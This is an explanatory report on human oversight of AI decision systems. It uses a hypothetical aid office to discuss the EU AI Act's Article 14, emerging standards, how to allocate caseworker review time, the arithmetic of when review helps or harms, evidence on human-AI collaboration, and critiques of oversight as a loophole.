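# Keeping people able to decide and AI decisions traceable as objectives of human oversight

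## The three objectives and what they mean

Human oversight of an AI system means that people deliberately monitor it while it is in use and have the power to intervene, to reduce harm. Rules and standards for AI set three objectives for this oversight. People must be able to monitor and control the system. They must keep their own judgement and skill instead of deferring to the system. They must also be able to trace afterwards how a decision came about.

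A hypothetical office that awards financial aid to households receives 2,000 applications a month. An AI component, meaning the part of a larger procedure whose output comes from an AI model, recommends granting or refusing each one. Each month 100 of these recommendations (5%) are wrong, meaning that a careful caseworker with the whole file would decide the other way. A full review takes 30 minutes, so reviewing every application in full would take 1,000 hours, but the office's five caseworkers have only 650 review hours between them (130 each). The office can fully review 1,300 applications and give the other 700 less than a full review, or it can spend nineteen and a half minutes on each of the 2,000. Nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. If the office picks the 1,300 at random and the caseworkers catch every error in them, about 35 wrong recommendations still go through.

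For example, a woman with two children loses her job in February and applies in March. The component recommends refusal because the income in last year's tax record is above the limit, even though her dismissal letter is on page six of the file.

For monitoring and control, a caseworker has to see the recommendation before the office acts on it, notice that the income figure is last year's, and be able to replace the refusal with a grant. Replacing the system's output with a person's decision is called an override. If twenty such refusals occur in a week, someone also has to be able to halt the component.

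Preserved judgement means that the caseworker could have decided this case herself. This requires decision-making capability, meaning the skill, information, time and authority to reach her own decision and enforce it. Here, she needs to know that the rules count current income, and she needs the letter, the half hour, and a signature that the payment software accepts.

Traceability matters when the woman appeals in June, because the office must then be able to reconstruct which income figure the component used and where it came from, which version of the model was running, what the component recommended, and how the caseworker responded.

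Each objective fails without the others. Suppose the office has a working stop button, but its caseworkers have agreed with the component for so long that they no longer form their own view. Nobody will think to press the button. A caseworker might read the letter and rightly conclude that the woman qualifies, but the caseworker cannot act on that judgement in time if the software sends out refusals at midnight and a manager takes ten days to approve an override. A log that contains the outdated tax year for every refusal since January doesn't help if nobody reads it. Even caseworkers with good judgement and full control need records. One of them can override this refusal and help this family, but without records the office cannot find the other families whose refusals were based on the same outdated figure.

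### Terms that are easy to confuse

The company that supplies the component is its provider, and the office that uses it in its work is the deployer. A caseworker whom the office assigns to monitor the component and intervene is an overseer, whatever their job title.

The definition of oversight given at the start condenses one from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. Oversight is "deliberate" in the sense that someone must have the task, along with the training and position in the organisation that go with it. A colleague who happens to notice an odd refusal is therefore not exercising oversight. Under the framework, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a person's presence does not by itself make oversight effective.

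That standard is harder to meet than it looks, because overseers also make mistakes. Suppose the caseworkers catch 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations but also overturn 3% of the 1,900 right ones. They add 57 new errors, so the office ends the month with 107 wrong decisions, seven more than if they had accepted every recommendation. Gaube and colleagues set out three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. At the second, they detect its errors and decide whether to override it. At the highest, they correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

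Oversight is narrower than human agency, though people often use the terms as synonyms. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) describes agency as the broad idea that people should control the important parts of their lives, and oversight as one specific way to support it. The applicant has agency too, and the office's website would damage it by misleading her into thinking that a person had read her file, even if the overseers were excellent.

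Two kinds of over-reliance also need separate names. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is following an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. A caseworker who approves forty refusals in an hour without opening the files is complacent. One who opens the file, reads the dismissal letter and still refuses because the screen shows "refuse" displays automation bias. The two often occur together, but they need different remedies. More review time, for example, may help the first caseworker but not the second.

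Traceability, transparency and explanation overlap even more. Transparency is the broadest. The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), by the European Commission's advisory High-Level Expert Group on AI, divides it into traceability, explainability and open communication about a system's limits. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what led to a decision, from the inputs and the model version to the human action. A decision record is the stored data that make this possible for one decision. An explanation gives the reason for the output. The office could hold a perfect decision record, rerun the model on the same inputs, get the same refusal, and still not know why the model refused. It could also have a fluent but false explanation, such as a screen that gives "income above limit" as the reason when the applicant's postcode caused the refusal. A faithful explanation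 gives the actual reason for the output. The expert group accepted that people cannot always explain why a model produced a given output, and named traceability among the measures to use when they can't.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The same list defines three modes of human involvement, and most later documents have kept the vocabulary.

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. In the aid office, no decision leaves the building until a caseworker has approved it.
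- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene while the system is being designed, and they monitor its operation. The component would decide applications itself, and caseworkers would watch the refusal rate, look at samples and step in when something seemed off.
- **Human-in-command:** people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it, if at all. The head of the office might rule that the component may recommend grants but never refusals, or switch it off after a change in the benefit rules.

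Kowald and colleagues illustrate the first mode with a physician who reviews a suggested diagnosis and the second with a remote operator who watches a self-driving car. They add a fourth mode, human-out-of-the-loop, in which people do not intervene at all, as on a fully automated stretch of a car assembly line.

An office can combine these modes. If it has caseworkers in the loop, it still needs somebody in command, because a caseworker working through single files cannot decide that the office should stop using the component. The labels describe a person's position, not whether that person achieves anything there. Putting caseworkers in the loop, which sounds like the strictest choice, gives them nineteen and a half minutes per file when they have 650 hours for 2,000 applications. That is about two thirds of the time a full review needs. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI,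 notes in its guide to human oversight that intervening in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

### From control rooms to the AI Act

Engineers met these problems long before lawyers did. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. In her account, the designer thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible, leaving the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

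Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost that skill, yet must take control when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant also depends on use, because people develop it only by applying it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

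Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms can alert the operator, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the task impossible for a more basic reason. The plant has a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so the operator cannot check in real time that it follows its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear why the operator should trust it over the computer's.

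Bainbridge's paper applies only partly to office work. It is an argument supported by scattered studies, and it concerns control rooms, where a fault may leave seconds to respond. An aid application can wait a few hours. The half-hour limit applied to people watching displays on which almost nothing changed, whereas a caseworker has a file to read and meets a wrong recommendation about once in twenty. The point about skill applies more closely. A caseworker who joined last year and has never seen an application without a recommendation attached belongs to the later generation that worried Bainbridge. Her last irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training people, is also relevant. If the component's error rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, each caseworker would get two wrong recommendations a month, which is little practice in spotting them. A later review,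 *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, used case studies from three domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained.

European policy took up the subject in 2019. The expert group presented its guidelines on 8 April, after more than 500 comments on a first draft, according to the European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). "Human agency and oversight" is the first of the guidelines' seven requirements. The assessment list of 2020 turned the requirements into questions and placed the three objectives under different headings. Questions about a stop button and training for overseers are under oversight, while the question of whether users might over-rely on the system is under agency and autonomy. The list asks under transparency, a separate requirement, whether one can trace which data and which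 model led to a decision.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the aid office's component is one of them. The wording below follows the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

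Paragraph 1 requires the provider to build the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies in particular where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

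Paragraph 3 requires the measures to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds some measures into the system, where that is technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. In the aid office, the provider could build in a lock that holds back every refusal letter until a caseworker has signed it, and could specify a rota of second reviews for the deployer to run.

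Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | In the aid office |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and detect and deal with anomalies | know that income comes from last year's tax record, and notice when refusals of newly unemployed people pile up |
| 4(b) | stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much | remember, after nineteen right recommendations, that the twentieth may be wrong |
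| 4(c) | interpret the output correctly, with the tools available | know whether "refuse" means that the applicant breaks a rule or only that she resembles people whom the office refused before |
| 4(d) | decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | grant the aid against the recommendation |
| 4(e) | intervene in the operation, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | halt the component without losing applications or sending out unreviewed refusals |

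Paragraph 5 concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, so it does not apply to the aid office. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The exception is for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the law considers the double check disproportionate.

The five clauses cover control well. Clause 4(d) deals with the single decision and 4(e) with the whole system, and an office needs both. The clauses cover judgement less thoroughly. Clause 4(b) uses "automation bias" for over-reliance in general, including complacency, and requires only that overseers remain aware of it, but people can be aware of a tendency and still have it. AESIA's non-binding guide, which uses an aid-granting system as one of its two worked examples, goes further and recommends a "forced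 error" mode to test whether users trust the system too much. Such an error, a deliberately wrong output inserted to see whether the overseer notices, is called a planted error. None of the five clauses covers maintaining skills over the years, which is Bainbridge's main worry. The closest provision is Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

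Article 14 does not cover traceability; the logging duties are in Article 12 and related articles. AESIA summarises paragraph 4 as a matter of "transparency, explainability and traceability", but this reads more into the paragraph than it says, since its clauses never mention records. Other schemes explicitly separate human oversight from traceability. MISSION KI, a voluntary German quality standard of November 2025 for systems below the Act's high-risk threshold, has one value for human supervision and control and another for transparency, and the OECD's *MISSION KI* catalogue entry lists "traceability & documentation" under transparency.

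The choice of heading matters mainly because it tends to decide who gets the work. An office that follows the headings can easily give the log to its IT department and oversight to the caseworkers' manager, and then nobody may read the log. Overseers need those records for monitoring, because a pattern like the stale tax year is easy to see across two hundred files but hard to recognise from one.

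### Where the rules stand in December 2026

Article 14 does not yet apply. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than a month before that date the EU adopted an amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

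- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which is where the aid office belongs;
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety law already regulates, listed in Annex I.

The amendment changed the timetable but not the wording of Article 14. Public bodies may have longer to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) separately lists August 2030 as the date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities under Article 111(2). That later deadline covers only systems already in service when the duties begin, so it would not apply to an office that buys its component in 2028.

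The technical standards are less settled than the law. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing a three-part "AI trustworthiness framework" to add detail to the Act's general wording. Part 3, the draft standard prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing from the German standards institute, shows that the draft came out on 7 August 2026 and that public comment closed on 7 October. That consultation is the latest stage on public record. The draft applies mainly to organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page.

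The table of contents that DIN published shows where the draft goes beyond Article 14. The draft has clauses on how quickly a person must be able to react, on overload, on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and on testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it. It also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions, each with its own requirements. The European standards also separate records from oversight, since logging has its own draft, Part 1, which went out for enquiry in May (CEN and CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

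The enquiry text may be close to the final one, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, that a draft with a positive enquiry can skip the formal vote, leaving the comments for the next version. Even a finished standard does not give its users legal cover at once. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must review the standard against the Act and publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal before a provider who follows it can rely on a presumption of conformity. This presumption means that authorities assume the system complies unless there is evidence that it does not.

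The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, is guidance and contains no requirements that an auditor could enforce. ISO/IEC (2025) issued it as a draft international standard, with German comments due by 16 February 2026, and the most recent public listings still show it at that stage. It is meant for organisations of every type, so it is more useful to a deployer such as the aid office than a European draft addressed mainly to suppliers. ISO/IEC describes its scope as "human control and monitoring of AI systems", which covers the first of the three objectives but does not mention the other two.

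## Deciding which decisions people keep

An office that adopts an AI component has to settle how much of each kind of decision stays with people. One answer rarely fits the whole office, because a wrong grant and a wrong refusal harm different people in different ways.

### From the possible harm to the form of oversight

For each kind of decision, the office first lists who would be harmed if the decision were wrong, and how. It then asks how quickly a person would have to react to prevent the harm, and whether the office could undo it afterwards.

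The answers lead to one of four arrangements. Under prior approval, nothing takes effect until a person in the loop has agreed to it. Under live monitoring, the system acts while people on the loop watch and step in. Under later review, people check decisions that have already taken effect and correct the wrong ones. Under the fourth arrangement, the office leaves the component out of the decision.

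If the harm would be permanent but a person has time to think, the office should require prior approval. If the office can easily correct a mistake, reviewing the decision later is enough and avoids delays. Live monitoring suits harm that builds up over many decisions, because people can spot the pattern before most of the damage is done. If the harm would be permanent and there is no time to react, a human overseer can't prevent it, so the office has to either set a technical limit on what the system can do or not automate the decision.

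| Decision in the aid office | Harm if it is wrong | Time to react | Can the office undo it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The office pays out money it shouldn't | Weeks | Mostly, though reclaiming money can hurt the household | Later review of a sample |
| Refusal | A household cannot pay for rent or food | Days | It can pay arrears but cannot reverse an eviction | Prior approval |
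| Many refusals with one cause | A whole group goes without aid | Hours, until the letters go out | Only in part | Live monitoring of refusal figures, with the power to halt |
| Accusation of fraud | Prosecution, loss of reputation | No deadline | Hardly | No automation |

Delay is also a harm, because every extra check makes all applicants wait. Medicine offers a measure of how much harm waiting can do. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on real requests for advice that general physicians had sent to specialists. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI's recommendations, depending on the model.

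### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The chosen arrangement puts a person in a position to prevent harm, but that person may still be unable to do so. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Most of the failures described below come from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data.

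Causal power means that the overseer's action can change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a pseudo-option. Rules and managers can also turn an option into a pseudo-option. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

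Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges use a score that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they often lacked the training to interpret it and sometimes followed it uncritically.

Self-control means the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. It depends heavily on the job, not only on the person's character. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles with so little to do that anyone's mind would wander. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that distraction had kept her from acting in time and that Uber's system did too little to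 make sure she was paying attention.

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Employees had to check the notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume, and many passed notices on without a proper review. The EDPS judged that the employees had, at least in theory, the power and the understanding to stop wrong notices.

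The four arrangements put different conditions at risk. Prior approval gives a caseworker causal power, provided the payment software waits for her signature, but her epistemic access suffers once she has more files than she has time to read. In live monitoring she sees the refusal rate but not the dismissal letter, so she can halt a run of wrong refusals but will miss a single one. Later review gives her no causal power over the initial harm. If she discovers in May that a March refusal was wrong, she can pay the arrears, but the family has already missed the rent. Without automation there is no system to oversee, but the caseworker still needs her half hour, and a target for closed files can distort her intentions just as badly.

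### What 650 hours can cover

The office's five caseworkers can fully review 1,300 of the 2,000 applications. Covering them all would take nearly eight.

If the head of the office requires prior approval for every file, each caseworker has to clear 400 files a month, or about twenty per working day, at nineteen and a half minutes each. People who are short of time skip whole steps rather than shortening each one. They read the form and the recommendation but skip the attachments, so they miss the dismissal letter on page six. Requiring approval for everything therefore weakens epistemic access on every file, including the ones where it matters most.

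The arrangement in the table uses the hours better. It works as long as the component recommends no more than 1,300 refusals a month. If it recommends 1,100, the caseworkers could review each one in full and have time left for 200 grants. They should pick those 200 at random, because otherwise the office learns nothing reliable about the grants it lets through.

An office can also use the system's uncertainty to decide which files people see. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes through automatically. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, people decide more accurately when they choose from such a set. In the aid office, a caseworker would get the files whose set contains both "grant" and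 "refuse".

This method would miss the error caused by the stale tax record. The component registers no uncertainty about whether last year's income was above the limit, so it would put forward only "refuse", and nobody would open the file. The 95% is also an average over cases like those used to set up the method, and it can fail to hold for a group that was rare among them, such as people laid off when a local factory closes. An office that uses uncertainty to select files therefore still needs the random sample.

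### When review adds more errors than it removes

Even if the office funds 1,000 hours and reviews everything in full, the review helps only if the caseworkers remove more errors than they add.

Let *c* be the share of wrong recommendations that they correct and *f* the share of right ones that they wrongly override. With 100 wrong and 1,900 right recommendations a month, the change in the number of right decisions is

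100*c* − 1,900*f*.

If the caseworkers correct 70 of the 100 errors, so that *c* is 0.7, everything depends on *f*:

| Right recommendations wrongly overridden | Errors removed | Errors added | Net gain | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 70 | 57 | 13 | 87 |
| 3.7% (break-even) | 70 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| 4% | 70 | 76 | −6 | 106 |

The break-even rate is 70 divided by 1,900, or about 3.7%. A difference of one percentage point can make a useful review harmful, because there are nineteen right recommendations for every wrong one. If *e* is the component's error rate, the break-even rate is *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*). If the component's error rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, the break-even rate would fall to 0.35%. The caseworkers could then wrongly overturn at most seven of 1,990 right recommendations without doing more harm than good.

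In simpler terms, review reduces errors only if more than half of all overrides are right. At 3%, 70 of the office's 127 overrides are right (55%), while at 4%, 70 of 146 are right (48%). An office can estimate this share by having a second caseworker redo a sample of overridden files without seeing the first decision.

Better selection raises the break-even rate. Suppose the office picks 1,300 files that contain 90 of the 100 errors, and the caseworkers still correct 70% of errors and wrongly override 3% of right recommendations. They remove 63 errors and add about 36, a gain of 27. That is twice the gain from reviewing all 2,000 files, and it takes 650 hours instead of 1,000.

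Some errors do more harm than others, but the sum counts them all equally. In a review of refusals, a wrong override costs the office a payment, while a right one gives a family the aid it is entitled to. If the office counts a wrongful refusal as three times as bad as a wrongful grant, overriding a refusal is worthwhile if the override is right more than one time in four. There is no technical answer to how much worse a wrongful refusal is, so the head of the office should set the figure openly instead of leaving each caseworker to guess.

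### How people and AI do together

These rates are invented, but researchers have measured how well people and AI decide together. The broadest comparison, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is already dated. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. On this scale, 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

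The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either, and beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One experiment produced both outcomes with the same set-up. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how the aid office works.

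AI has since come to outperform people at many more tasks, and the best evidence is from medicine. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, which made no significant difference to their scores. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the physicians who worked without it. In later trials, AI did improve clinicians' performance. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who used an AI system built for collaboration scored 7 to 10 points higher than those with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Physicians in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* had the right diagnosis among their top three 75% of the time with AI and 62% without, after statistical adjustment.

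Physicians can improve with AI help and still do worse than the AI alone. In 2026, Wu and colleagues extended their study with a randomised trial of 101 physicians, who had access to GPT-5.4 for some of their cases. Access raised their scores, but not to the level of leading models working alone. The physicians exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the model on average and left out many of its useful recommendations. Including those would have made their answers better than both the model's and the ones they gave. The gap is wider for rare diseases. In *RareLens* (2026), the model completed the whole task successfully in 21.3% of cases, physicians with its help in 10.0%, and physicians without it in 0.8%.

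*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts needed for the break-even calculation. 46 physicians answered 736 dermatology questions, then saw an AI assistant's answers and sources and could change their own answers. The assistant clearly helped them. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

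The same decisions look worse when judged as oversight of the assistant. The counts imply that the assistant alone was right in 644 cases (87.5%), 36 more than the physicians who had its help. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the assistant was wrong (a catch rate of 34%) and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (a false override rate of 10.4%). At that catch rate, they would have matched the assistant's accuracy with a false override rate of 4.8%.

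| Study | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Chanda and colleagues (right answers) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| *RareLens* (complete success) | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science*. In the test cases, the system or physician had to ask questions and order tests step by step before settling on a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference works. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The cases were simulations, and the physicians worked individually, without specialist colleagues. Because the study compared the system with physicians working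 without it, the results show which diagnosed better but not whether a physician who reviews the system's diagnosis improves it.

Evidence on the other side comes from Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, which describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. People and models made different errors, which partly cancelled out. The study pooled several opinions, though, which is different from letting one person overrule a machine. It supports having caseworkers reach their own view and then combining it with the component's, but gives little support for having them just sign off on a recommendation.

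### The case for letting the better decider decide

These results suggest that if the component decides better alone than with a caseworker who can overrule it, the caseworker's involvement harms people. At a false override rate of 4%, oversight leads the aid office to make six more wrong decisions a month, or 72 a year. Anyone who defends the oversight has to explain what those 72 households get in return. Three answers are common, and they support different amounts of human involvement.

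One reason to keep a decision with a person is accountability. Somebody must answer for the decision and a machine cannot, but this doesn't require a person to approve every file. The head of the office can answer for choosing to use the component, for its tested error rate and for repairing its mistakes. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A caseworker who signs a file without reading the attachments lacks some of that epistemic access, so the signature adds little accountability.

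Rarity alone does not favour people, although defenders of human review also point to rare cases as those where a person's common sense should count for most. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), unaided physicians did worst on rare diseases, and AI help brought their accuracy to between 47% and 50% for both common and rare diseases. The caseworker has an advantage because she can use evidence that the component doesn't. She can read the dismissal letter, while the component works from the tax record. If the provider upgrades the component to read every attachment, this advantage shrinks, and the office should measure again.

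Legitimacy is the reason for keeping a decision with people that doesn't depend on error rates. A person who is about to lose aid may have a claim to a hearing by somebody who can listen and change their mind, even if the hearing makes the result no more accurate. The claim is strong for refusals and weak for grants, since few people want a hearing before they receive money. Only a real hearing satisfies it, and an official who approves forty refusals an hour doesn't give one.

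For the aid office, the result is close to the table of arrangements. Caseworkers keep the refusals and spend half an hour on each, because refused applicants have the strongest claim to a hearing and their files are the most likely to contain something the component missed. Grants go out on the component's recommendation, if the law allows it, and caseworkers check a sample. If the office then finds that fewer than half of the overrides are right, it should change how it reviews before it adds more review. The medical trials do not show what the office would find, because they involve physicians and mostly strong models. Nobody has published a similar three-way comparison for aid decisions.

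### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, raised a more hostile objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after reviewing 41 policy documents. Such policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them, but Green found little evidence that people are able to do this job. If they can't, the requirement gives the public false reassurance and lets an agency use an algorithm that it would otherwise have had to repair or abandon. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote Green's conclusion that these policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and to avoid answering for the harm.

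The EDPS recounts that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, recommended unsafe or incorrect ones in several cases. Its providers had assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

When such an arrangement fails, the overseer is the obvious person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this position the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber. She was at fault because she was watching a show, but Uber had designed a job that required her to stare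 at a road for hours while the car drove itself.

The four conditions help to show when blame is fair. If a caseworker had the letter, the half hour and the authority to decide, and refused the woman anyway, the office can fairly hold the caseworker responsible. If the caseworker had only nineteen and a half minutes and a manager who discouraged overrides, whoever set those terms is mostly responsible.

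Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that people can in fact oversee it as proposed. The public would also have a say in whether the plan goes ahead. For the aid office, this would mean measuring *c* and *f* in a trial before it sends any real letters.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), the Oxford legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable but proposes treating them as democracies treat officials. Democracies have never relied on officials to be competent and honest, so they limit terms of office, require reasons, divide decisions among several people and let courts overturn them. Laux wants similar safeguards for overseers, designed to catch some of their failures. He also distinguishes oversight that is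 required before a decision can be made, such as prior approval, from oversight that corrects a decision the system has already made, because the two fail in different ways and need different safeguards.

This answers half of Green's objection. Rotating caseworkers, requiring written reasons and sending some files to a second reader would make the aid office less dependent on any one person's attention. But distrust takes up review time, and two independent full reviews per file would cut the office's capacity from 1,300 applications to 650. No arrangement of overseers can make a bad component good, so Green's demand for proof before use still stands. An office can follow both approaches by testing the component and the caseworkers first, then organising the work on the assumption that each will sometimes fail.

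### When a recommendation already counts as the decision

The law gives organisations an incentive to name a person as the decision-maker. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and rest "solely" on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues point out that most systems escape this rule because a person plays some role in them, and that it may be hard to find out what that role is.

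The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to agree to, carry out or end a contract. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that the agency only supplied information and the bank made the decision. On the facts before the court, a low score almost always led to refusal. The court also found that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap, because the bank did not know how the score was produced and the agency would not have to explain it.

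If Article 22 applies, an automated decision is lawful only if the person explicitly consents, it is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. When the basis is consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

The ruling concerned a company that passes a score to a bank, so applying it to an aid office that runs a component in-house is a matter of interpretation. But the reasoning carries over easily. If caseworkers refuse almost everyone the screen marks "refuse", and do so because of that recommendation, the recommendation is in effect the decision. EDPS, which offers practical advice and not a legal interpretation, recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it decided alone. It cites the police in Durham, England, where officers formally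 decided on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed an algorithm's estimate of the risk of reoffending.

A high rate of agreement does not prove that people are deferring. At a false override rate of 3%, the aid office's caseworkers agree with the component in 1,873 of 2,000 cases, or 94%, after reading every file in full. Caseworkers who read nothing and overrode 127 files at random would agree with it just as often. To distinguish the two groups, a court or an auditor would have to check which files the caseworkers overrode, what evidence they had opened before overriding them, and whether anyone had ever obstructed them.

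## Building the monitoring and the means to intervene

In the aid office, caseworkers will approve refusals, check a sample of grants and watch the refusal figures. For this to work, the office needs signals that reveal a fault in time to act on it, and controls that reliably do what the caseworker intends.

### The monitoring loop and its three layers

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a control loop. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk in what they find, decide whether to act, and intervene. Their intervention changes the system, so they monitor again. In the March case, a caseworker notices that the income figure is last year's, realises that a wrong refusal could leave the family without rent money, decides that the dismissal letter settles the matter, and grants the aid. She then has to check that the money went out, because the payment software may not have applied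 her override.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three parts of an overseer's epistemic access: having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. The dismissal letter on page six is available but easy to miss, so the office would probably gain more by moving it to the first screen than by telling caseworkers to pay attention.

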